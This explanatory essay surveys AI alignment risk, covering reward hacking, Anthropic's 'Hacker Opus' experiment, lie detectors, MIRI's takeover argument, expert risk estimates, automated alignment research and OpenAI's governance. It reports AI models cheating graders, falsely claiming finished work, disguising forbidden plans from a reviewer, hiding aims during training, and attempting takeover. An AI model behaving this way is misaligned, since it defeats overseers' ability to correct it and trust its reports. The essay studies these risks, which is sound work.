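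Other people can't check this evidence, and Dalrymple warns them against changing their minds just because he is convinced. A model that understands what is good would give much the same answers in conversation as one that imitates what wise people approve of. The podcast's account also calls for caution because its host had Claude Fable 5, a model Dalrymple rates highly, write it.

### Human values in the training text

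In 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and other researchers debated whether an AI could ever understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Pretraining on human writing removed much of the difficulty of teaching an AI what people value. A network can't predict novels, court judgments and advice columns well without learning what people regard as kind or cruel, so developers can ask a model to be "harmless" and expect it to know roughly what they mean.

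Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, accepts much of this. In early 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would alone produce a misaligned model that caused a catastrophe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he lowered that to 1–5%, because larger models had remained text predictors rather than becoming agents with their own aims. He worries mostly about the training that follows pretraining.

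MIRI's *The Problem* objects that a model can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having human values. It compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which guided them well until people invented junk food. Training might similarly produce aims that match the developers' only under familiar conditions. The comparison is imperfect because early humans had no description of what evolution was selecting for, whereas a language model has read many descriptions of good behaviour before reinforcement learning starts.

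Both sides can draw on a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to do one bad thing, which was to write code full of security holes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports that in unrelated conversations, the model then suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

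The model had apparently learned from its training text that these kinds of badness go together. If so, training a model in a few good habits might improve its behavior just as widely, which is why some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, thought the result could be very good news. But it also shows that narrow training can make a model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover.

In a more hopeful experiment, Hubinger's team gave a model invented documents about a type of AI that flatters the system grading it, and about that AI's other habits. When the team trained the model in some of the habits, it picked up the rest. Hubinger thinks developers might do the same with a description of a good AI, training the traits that are easy to check and letting the model pick up the others.

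### Correcting failures as they appear

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment with aviation safety. He argues that no grand theory explains why aircraft crash, but investigators find a cause such as metal fatigue, inspectors start looking for it, and crashes of that kind stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* answers with a story in which slow, dim demons enslave Decker. They beat him for every mistake and every attempt to escape, so he soon stops both. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies great strength. They have corrected every failure they noticed, but they know only how he behaves while he is weak.

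Paul Christiano, who gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, calls the available corrections "promising but partial". His criticism has particular weight because he helped to invent training on human feedback. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. He says current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. According to Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, one consequence is that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

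Training that penalizes cheating can still encourage cheating that is hard to detect. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an honest success or for undetected cheating, and deducts 1 point for cheating it catches. If honest attempts succeed half the time, they average 0.5 points. Crude cheating that is caught half the time averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points, so training suppresses it. Subtler cheating that is caught only a tenth of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so training encourages it. The penalty would have to be more than 4 points for honest work to score higher than the subtler cheating, and no penalty affects cheating that the grader never catches.

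The danger of this cheating depends on how far it spreads. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by training a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Such tasks are often faulty or impossible, so a model can succeed only by cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated in dozens of recorded cases. But on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and when somebody tried to persuade it to escape onto the internet, it refused that too.

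The one exception was that the researchers could get Hacker Opus to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

Optimists can fairly point out that, unlike the insecure code in the earlier experiment, the cheating did not make the model bad in general. But much ordinary work looks graded, including anything with a sales target, a customer rating or an automatic test. Christiano expects models that developers train in a hurry to keep pursuing scores in the real world, according to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Hacker Opus supports his view for work that looks graded. Nobody can yet predict whether a given training run will produce narrow or broad misbehaviour, and Hubinger lists such predictions among the things the field most needs.

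Researchers have also tried to remove a model's tendency to cheat instead of punishing the results. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave trained simple detectors to recognise lies from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for answers in which the detectors found none. Garriga-Alonso, who was surprised that it was so easy, reports that lies fell from 25% to 5% and that the detectors kept working although nobody updated them during training.

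Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a later experiment that applied a similar idea to reward hacking. The start-up Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of the answers, which it told them not to open. After ordinary training, the models opened the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a detector inside the model to penalise cheating during training, and says this sharply reduced it. It has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier ones. One of the researchers expects larger models to represent concepts like cheating more cleanly, which would make the detectors more accurate.

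MIRI argues that if developers reject models with dangerous-looking thoughts, they may drive those thoughts "underground" and lose the warning signs. An essay that Westover and Khandelwal helped write for Redwood Research's blog similarly argues that undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time, because developers keep fixing the misaligned agents they detect but nothing removes the ones they miss.

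Suppose that of every 100 models a developer might produce, 80 are aligned, 15 are misaligned in ways tests can detect, and 5 are misaligned in ways they can't. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again from scratch, the model it finally keeps has a 5 in 85 chance of being misaligned, or about 6%. Without testing, the chance would be 20%, so the tests help a lot even though they can't detect any of the misalignment that remains.

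Suppose the developer retrains the 15 failures instead, and half become aligned while the other half only learn to pass the tests. The chance of hidden misalignment is then 12.5%, more than twice as high. Testing helps in both cases, so the optimists are right that correction reduces the risk. But a developer who used the test results to retrain the model could easily overestimate the reduction.

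### Could the first failure be the last?

Learning from mistakes also requires people to remain in control after making them. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will, because a new model would not suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. Each model is very expensive to build, improves fairly slowly during training, and has so far been only somewhat better than its predecessor.

MIRI argues that developers of superintelligence would have to succeed on the "first critical try". To complete a long project, a system must keep pursuing its aim when something unexpected gets in the way, just as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Being switched off or retrained would interfere with almost any aim, and having more resources would help achieve it. A capable system with the wrong aim would therefore do best to behave well while it was weak and pursue that aim openly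 only when it could succeed.

If that is right, developers would learn little from good behaviour in tests, since they can't give a system a real chance to take over to see what it does. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power. Developers could properly test their theory of alignment only once, and if it failed, there might be nobody left to learn from the failure.

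The argument is strongest if AI passes quickly from harmless to overwhelming. One commenter on *The Problem* thought a takeover would be about three times less likely if people first had three years to work with near-human AI. That would be a substantial gain, though a third of MIRI's own figure is still about 30%. A Lawfare reviewer found the central thesis of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, unproven, and thought it depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

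Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. This would not require one overwhelmingly powerful model. According to Wiblin's summary, the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to seize full control. The attack involved hundreds of agents, which weakens the objection that no single model will be powerful enough to take over.

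Christiano also expects faster change than Garriga-Alonso does. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

Even so, a bad incident doesn't have to end in a takeover. Zvi, who shares much of Christiano's concern, says it could stop earlier if the AI gets its high score and has no further use for control, if the AI holds back because of the risks, or if people notice in time. These possibilities make a takeover less certain, but they are not safeguards that anyone has built.

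The third premise is also weak because a misaligned model might not need to take over anything itself. If developers use it to help train the next model, it could pass its aims on to a more capable successor, which could act on them later. Garriga-Alonso relies on the same handover working in people's favour, with each aligned model helping people align the next. If each handover independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 90%. If each has a 90% chance, it falls to about 35%. Catching and repairing errors between handovers would improve those odds, provided people can still recognise the errors.

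### How well do current models behave?

Garriga-Alonso describes current AIs as "really nice and somewhat naive", like the world's smartest twelve-year-old. He thinks the best-known examples of deception mostly show models trying to please. In one test by Apollo Research, a simulated trading agent received an illegal tip about a merger, and its managers told it everyone was counting on it. The agent bought the shares and hid the reason. He argues it had inferred what its managers wanted. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged them.

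The break-ins of 2026 happened after he published his essay, and they count against his observation that each new release seemed to reduce reward hacking. They are weaker evidence against his claim that nobody had seen a model plot to take over the world, since the agents' actions in July seem to have been aimed mainly at how the test was scored.

Hubinger agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between a future based on the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and one based on an average person's, he would probably choose Claude's. He remains very worried because he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the alignment problem.

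His first concern is supervision. Developers have a correct answer to train towards when a person can read a record of what a model did and see what was wrong, but they lose that once the work is too complicated for anyone to judge. In November 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, although some records were so long that reviewers needed help from another model. Christiano expects this to change soon. In October 2026, he told BetaKit (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*) that people would find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and would have to rely on AI to review AI. He also said that training on human feedback would "probably break down at some point".

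Hubinger's second concern is the range of characters a model can imitate. A weak model might imitate a science-fiction villain and attempt crude blackmail, which would be easy to catch. It can also imitate a misaligned superintelligence, but only badly, so training doesn't favour that character. A more capable model could imitate one well, and that character would be much better at hiding its aims. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned characters at 10–15%.

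He noted in 2025 that the misaligned characters seen by then wrote their bad intentions openly in their reasoning. That is less reassuring now, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than the previous model's.

Hubinger worries most about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. His argument has four steps. Companies will pay for AI that can do such jobs, and the jobs reward gathering money and influence. Enough training on them produces a system that consistently pursues long-term goals. Most such systems would have reason to pretend to be aligned during training, so that developers leave their goals alone. Once a system is pretending successfully, grading its results no longer corrects its goals. In 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%, and in 2025 he still considered it the most worrying route.

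The third step is the most disputable. Developers start from a model that has already learned from human text and been trained in good conduct, so it may not protect its goals as many other conceivable systems would. Garriga-Alonso expects such a model to accept correction if developers ask it to during training. MIRI and Hubinger reply, in different ways, that training which strongly rewards power-seeking will eventually change the model's initial dispositions. By late 2025, developers had done too little training on long tasks to show who was right.

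Some newer evidence comes from simulated businesses. Hubinger had cited one of these, Vending-Bench, as a task that would reward power-seeking if developers trained on it. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Claude, which many people consider the most aligned model, plays ruthlessly in such simulations while GPT models play fair. Dalrymple blames a training method called inoculation prompting. When using it, Anthropic tells a model during some of its training that cheating is acceptable there, so that cheating doesn't teach the model to see itself as bad. He thinks this also taught Claude that tests are games in which bad conduct doesn't count.

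His explanation may be wrong, but if it is right, a fix for one kind of misbehaviour caused another. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* says its author basically trusts current models a great deal, but mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. That reason for trust disappears as the models become more capable.

### What probability do experts give to catastrophe?

The table gives the best-known estimates and what each one refers to. The figures for surveyed researchers and superforecasters are medians from the 2023 AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, respectively.

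| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Human extinction | Not stated | No aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Not stated | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control over AI | One year | None; higher at full speed | Nearer 10% than 1% |
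| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | "Existential threat" | Not stated | None | Over 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, another statement | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | None | 10% |
| Leike, August 2023 | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | Not stated | None | 10–90% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | None | 25% |
| Hubinger, early 2024 | Catastrophe from training on long tasks | Not stated | None | 20–25% |
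| Ryan Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | Not stated | International coordination and heavy investment in safety | 7% |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | Not stated | Even without further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe loss of human power | Not stated | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |

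Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they describe different events. Dalrymple's estimate is for extinction. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power gradually, and that this is not necessarily bad. Christiano would count an end to human control as a takeover even if everyone survived, so his estimate could treat as a failure a future that Dalrymple's treats as a success.

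The estimates also cover different periods. Hinton's 10% over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 0.5% a year, and Christiano's figure for the next year is roughly twenty times that.

The conditions under which AI is built make a larger difference. Suppose someone accepted Christiano's 50% for a world that builds AI as fast as it can and Greenblatt's 7% for a world that coordinates and invests heavily in safety, ignoring that the two estimates are for different events. If *q* is the chance that the world takes the fast route, the overall risk is 0.5*q* + 0.07(1 − *q*), which is 11% if *q* is 0.1 and 46% if *q* is 0.9. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give very different answers because one expects more political cooperation. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily "on how much people try".

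The estimates are also unstable. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains why his estimate had risen from 3.38% in just over a year. Neither estimate can be justified to two decimal places. Christiano says there are no similar past cases from which to calculate a rate, so any number is an opinion. The opinions aren't independent either, because these people have read one another's arguments and often rely on the same experiments. The table is better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of the risk.

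### Supervising systems more capable than people

Leike and Hubinger differ on how reassuring current models are, but agree that nobody has yet tested alignment methods on clearly superhuman systems. Greenblatt told Transformer that the simplest methods of using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

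Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, took a similar view in a June 2026 interview with Reed. He thought that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence, and superintelligence in about two to three years.

Researchers can simulate the problem by asking people with little expertise to supervise a model that knows more than they do, then having experts check the results. Garriga-Alonso finds these tests encouraging. But they work because the experts know the right answers, and nobody could check the results if a system surpassed every expert.

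## Is safety research catching up with AI capabilities?

No index tracks progress in safety research the way Epoch's tracks capabilities, so a comparison has to rely on forecasts, counts of people and money, and a few experiments. Most of this evidence suggests that safety research is behind and isn't catching up. The best reason to think that could change is that AI systems have started to do some of the research.

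### Forecasts of which comes first

The most direct forecast comes from Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, where forecasters estimate the chance that people will solve the control problem before anyone creates "weak" AGI, the easier of the site's two AGI milestones. In December 2024, the median estimate among 212 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 4.5%. If all the estimates counted equally, the more hopeful half averaged at least 8%.

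Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, explains that the control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping an AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. The answer is "no" if a solution comes after AGI, even if it comes before superintelligence. The forecast was 10% when the essay appeared. It may have fallen later partly because forecasters expected AGI sooner, since the median date for weak AGI moved from 2037 to 2028 by that October.

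AGI is a strict deadline, because a guarantee found after it would count as a failure even if it came before superintelligence. As of October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected about 33 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, with a range from 9 months to over 11 years. Researchers could solve the problem in that time with help from very capable AI.

The 1% is also a rough estimate. The median, the mean and the number of forecasters were the same in November 2025 as eleven months earlier, so apparently nobody new had answered during a period of rapid progress. Forecasters who won't learn the result for years have little reason to update their answers. The forecasts are good evidence that few of them expected a complete solution before AGI, but not that the chance is 1% rather than 5%.

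Forecasters thought more time would help. On another Metaculus question, they put the existential risk from AGI at 40% if it arrives between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrives in the 2030s.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team that would try, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. The team would need evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety communities it had solved these problems. This standard is demanding, but looser than a proof or a justified numerical bound.

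The team of about 25 people lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The New Yorker later found that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

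Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not reply to his questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company had to improve its safety work to match the stakes. They emphasized testing models under development more than theorizing about future ones.

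On the day OpenAI announced the goal, Metaculus user NMorrison (2023) posted *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, a forecasting question with a deadline of 30 June 2027. In September 2025, the forecast from 215 forecasters was 1%. This is weak evidence about alignment research elsewhere, because the question depends on an announcement from OpenAI, which has broken up the team responsible.

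Some of the work moved to Anthropic with Leike. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune listed among the researchers who left OpenAI, co-wrote the report on Anthropic's main experiment in automating alignment research.

On a question related to NMorrison's, 35 people forecast what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. They expected about 41%. This is a share of experts, not a probability, but it suggests that forecasters are much less pessimistic about techniques being "sufficient" than about the problem being "solved".

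### How many people work on safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, 600 were in technical research and 500 in fields such as policy and advocacy. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source whose figures call for some caution, puts growth in technical staff at 21% a year, which would double their number about every three and a half years.

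Counts of capability researchers are much rougher than counts of safety researchers. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Aschenbrenner compared 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, a ratio of more than 300 to one. He based the 100,000 partly on 30,000 people attending a single conference. If that total had stayed the same while the safety field doubled, the ratio would now be about 170 to one.

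The safety count covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many people in universities and AI companies. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate of "several thousand people" that includes them. The count also overcounts, because some of the organisations do a good deal of other work. Some research advances both safety and capabilities. Training on human feedback, for example, began as alignment research and also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

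The funding figures are worse. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding for safety research at $110–130 million in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is over $100 billion, roughly 800 times as much, although revenue is not research spending. The philanthropic figure excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. It is also dated, because LawZero's government grants alone exceeded it in September 2026.

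Staffing and funding figures don't show how fast either field is advancing. According to Asianet Newsable, Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind until he resigned in September 2026, wrote that capabilities were improving much faster than alignment research. He said the understanding of how to train AI systems to "deeply want what we want" was "extremely rudimentary". He pointed to AI agents that had solved difficult mathematical problems and to the attack on Hugging Face. The mathematical results are good evidence of fast progress in capabilities, and the attack shows that containment failed, but neither measures the pace of alignment research.

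Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike has said models are becoming more aligned with every generation. He and Chughtai could both be right, because developers can improve the behaviour of today's models without learning how to align much more capable ones.

### Having AI do the research

The Superalignment team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and then run many copies of it. People would have to align only a system whose work they could still check, which Leike considers much easier than aligning a superintelligence themselves.

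*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated alignment research would work over several generations of AI agents. People and the current agents study how to align the next, slightly more capable agent, then estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which joins the team working on its successor. People hand over more of the research at each step. The plan works only if the first agent is not scheming and every step is small enough for the older agents to manage.

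Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an early trial in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one, as people might one day have to train models more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the stronger model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers achieved 0.23 in seven days. The AI researchers achieved 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method scored only 0.47 on programming tasks and made no significant difference when Anthropic applied it to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.

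Anthropic's larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI models research ten problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, a copy chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules banned training on test questions or on answers copied from a stronger model, and another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for violations.

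A separate program then measured how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Each problem had three to five tests, and the program combined their results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model's score on one of them scored zero overall. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

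The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models misbehaved less on almost every problem.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours for an idea. The AI overtook the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. The AI cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Starting the AI from a human idea made no clear difference to its results.

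The comparison overstates the AI's advantage because the AI kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic reports in its summary that on deception the AI closed 85% of the distance and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The AI's lead over the best human proposal was 20%.

The AI also depended on published human research. Of its methods for reducing flattery, 98% used one known technique, training the model on its own answers that didn't flatter. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the result for flattery fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each version only once. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI can quickly apply and tune known ideas than that it can find new ones.

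Their last trial came closest to the plan for successive generations. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the distance on Petri's audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples.

This is an impressive result, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score, and the audit covered only the ten known problems. The two models were 2 points apart on the Epoch index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. A good audit score can also mislead. In its September account of the security incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment.

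The AIs doing the research sometimes cheated. A monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But the monitor relied partly on the AI's written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may cheat without revealing it in their reasoning.

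### Would anyone notice the mistakes?

An AI that does safety research could scheme and sabotage its work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan to automate this research could fail even without sabotage, because honest AIs could still produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment. People would then go ahead with the next agent, whereas they would know to stop if the AIs had found no way to align it.

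Much of alignment research depends on judgments that people make badly. Researchers have to study substitutes for real danger, such as tests of honesty, and then judge what the results mean for the danger itself. If developers train an AI to make such judgments in ways people approve of, the mistakes that remain will be the ones people miss.

Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a good test for scheming but gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand studies by them may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

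AI models already misreport their work. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning encourages this, because a model that points out faults in its own work gets a lower grade. Transformer's writer worries that such habits could grow with each generation of models, until a model told to check its work carefully would only make it look checked.

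Human researchers also make mistakes, and in most sciences later experiments expose them. In alignment, a mistake could go unnoticed until a misaligned system is released.

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem because they used fixed tests, rather than human opinion, to decide which methods worked. But that approach works only for failures that already have a test. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward, though neither is ready. Developers could train AI on work that people can check and hope that its good habits carry over to work people can't check, or they could break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check.

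### A model with two speeds

AI speeds up capability research too, so it matters which kind of research gains more. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace AGI is 5 years away and a guarantee is 15. If AI multiplies the speed of capability research by *a* and the speed of safety research by *s*, AGI arrives after 5/*a* years and the guarantee after 15/*s*.

| Capability speed (*a*) | Safety speed (*s*) | AGI | Guarantee | Order |
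|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 15 years | AGI first by 10 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | AGI first by 5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 years | 15 years | AGI first by 12.5 years |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | Both together |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | Guarantee first by about 7 months |

Doubling both speeds halves the gap but does not change the order. The guarantee comes first only if 15/*s* is less than 5/*a*, so *s* must be more than three times *a*.

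This becomes harder the longer it takes for AI to start speeding up research. If both fields first continue at today's pace for *t* years, 5 − *t* years of work remain on AGI and 15 − *t* on the guarantee. After two years, AI would have to speed up safety research more than 4.3 times as much as capability research for the guarantee to come first. After four years, the ratio would have to be more than 11. A plan to wait for an AI as good as a human alignment researcher could run into this difficulty, because such an AI may itself be close to AGI.

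The fixed dates make the order look certain, when in fact nobody knows how much work either goal requires. A simple way to include that uncertainty is to treat each arrival as random, with a constant chance per year and the same average waits of 5 and 15 years. AGI then has a rate of 1/5 a year and the guarantee 1/15, so the chance that AGI comes first is:

(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/15) = 75%

If safety research speeds up by a factor of *s* and AI capabilities by a factor of *a*, the guarantee's chance of coming first is *s* / (*s* + 3*a*). Doubling both speeds leaves that chance at 25%. It reaches 50% when *s* is three times *a*, and 90% only when *s* is 27 times *a*.

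The random version probably overstates the chance that the guarantee comes first. It gives a 6% chance of a guarantee in the first year, as though a single lucky discovery could be enough, but a real guarantee would probably need many separate advances. It also assumes that a guarantee is possible. If there were a 40% chance that nobody could ever produce one, the 25% would fall to 15%. The two dates also aren't really independent, because some safety research can't start until more capable systems exist to study.

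Capability research also gets faster feedback than alignment research. Developers can see at once whether a benchmark score has risen. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make experiments on those failures slow. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

The need for human checking could hold safety research back further, as Aschenbrenner suggested in 2023. If people had to do a quarter of the safety work, AI could make safety research at most four times as fast. If capability research doubled in speed, the guarantee could come before AGI only if people did less than a sixth of the safety work.

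Other assumptions favour safety. If AGI is 24 years away, as the expert panel's median of 2050 implies, a guarantee that takes 15 years to develop would arrive first, even without help from AI. Safety research would need less than 15 years to meet a weaker standard, and a policy that slowed capability research would give it more than 5 years before AGI.

The safety field's small size could also become an advantage, because adding the same number of AI researchers to both fields would enlarge safety by a much greater proportion. Suppose companies ran AI agents equal to 10,000 researchers and assigned half to safety and half to capabilities. Using the counts above, the safety workforce would grow from 600 to 5,600 and the capability workforce from 100,000 to 105,000. If research speed grows with the square root of labour, as in the simple model used earlier, safety research would go about 3.1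 times as fast as before and capability research about 1.02 times as fast. The ratio between these speedups is almost exactly the threefold advantage that the guarantee requires.

This result depends on companies giving half of the agents to safety, and on the agents being as good at alignment research as at capability research. If safety received 2% of the agents, the highest figure reported for the Superalignment team's share of computing power, safety's advantage would fall from about 3 to 1.1.

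## Whose interests would an AGI serve?

An AGI that perfectly obeyed its owner would serve the public only as far as the owner did. Suppose a health insurer tells one to reduce claim payments without breaking the law. The system works out which patients will abandon a claim if asked for one more form, and sends each of them a polite, truthful letter requesting it. The system has done what its owner intended, so it is aligned, but the patients are worse off.

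Alignment research can't fix this, because nothing has malfunctioned. The public has to rely on companies' promises and on whoever can enforce them.

### OpenAI's promise to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and has the same mission.

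OpenAI's original plan would have ended the non-profit's control of the company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities and can take them to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the restructuring for more than a year, working with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, she wanted to prevent profit from diluting the safety mission, keep the non-profit in control, and ensure that it was treated fairly in the deal. She withdrew any objection only once OpenAI had agreed to terms. Under those terms, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who may consider only the mission on safety questions. A Foundation committee can also stop the release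 of a model.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out when the staff were ready to leave. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation has become less likely to try again.

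OpenAI has made a firmer promise to Microsoft than to humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the companies' 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until someone verifies that AGI exists or until 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft can go to court if OpenAI breaks that contract, but members of the public have no contract with OpenAI about its mission.

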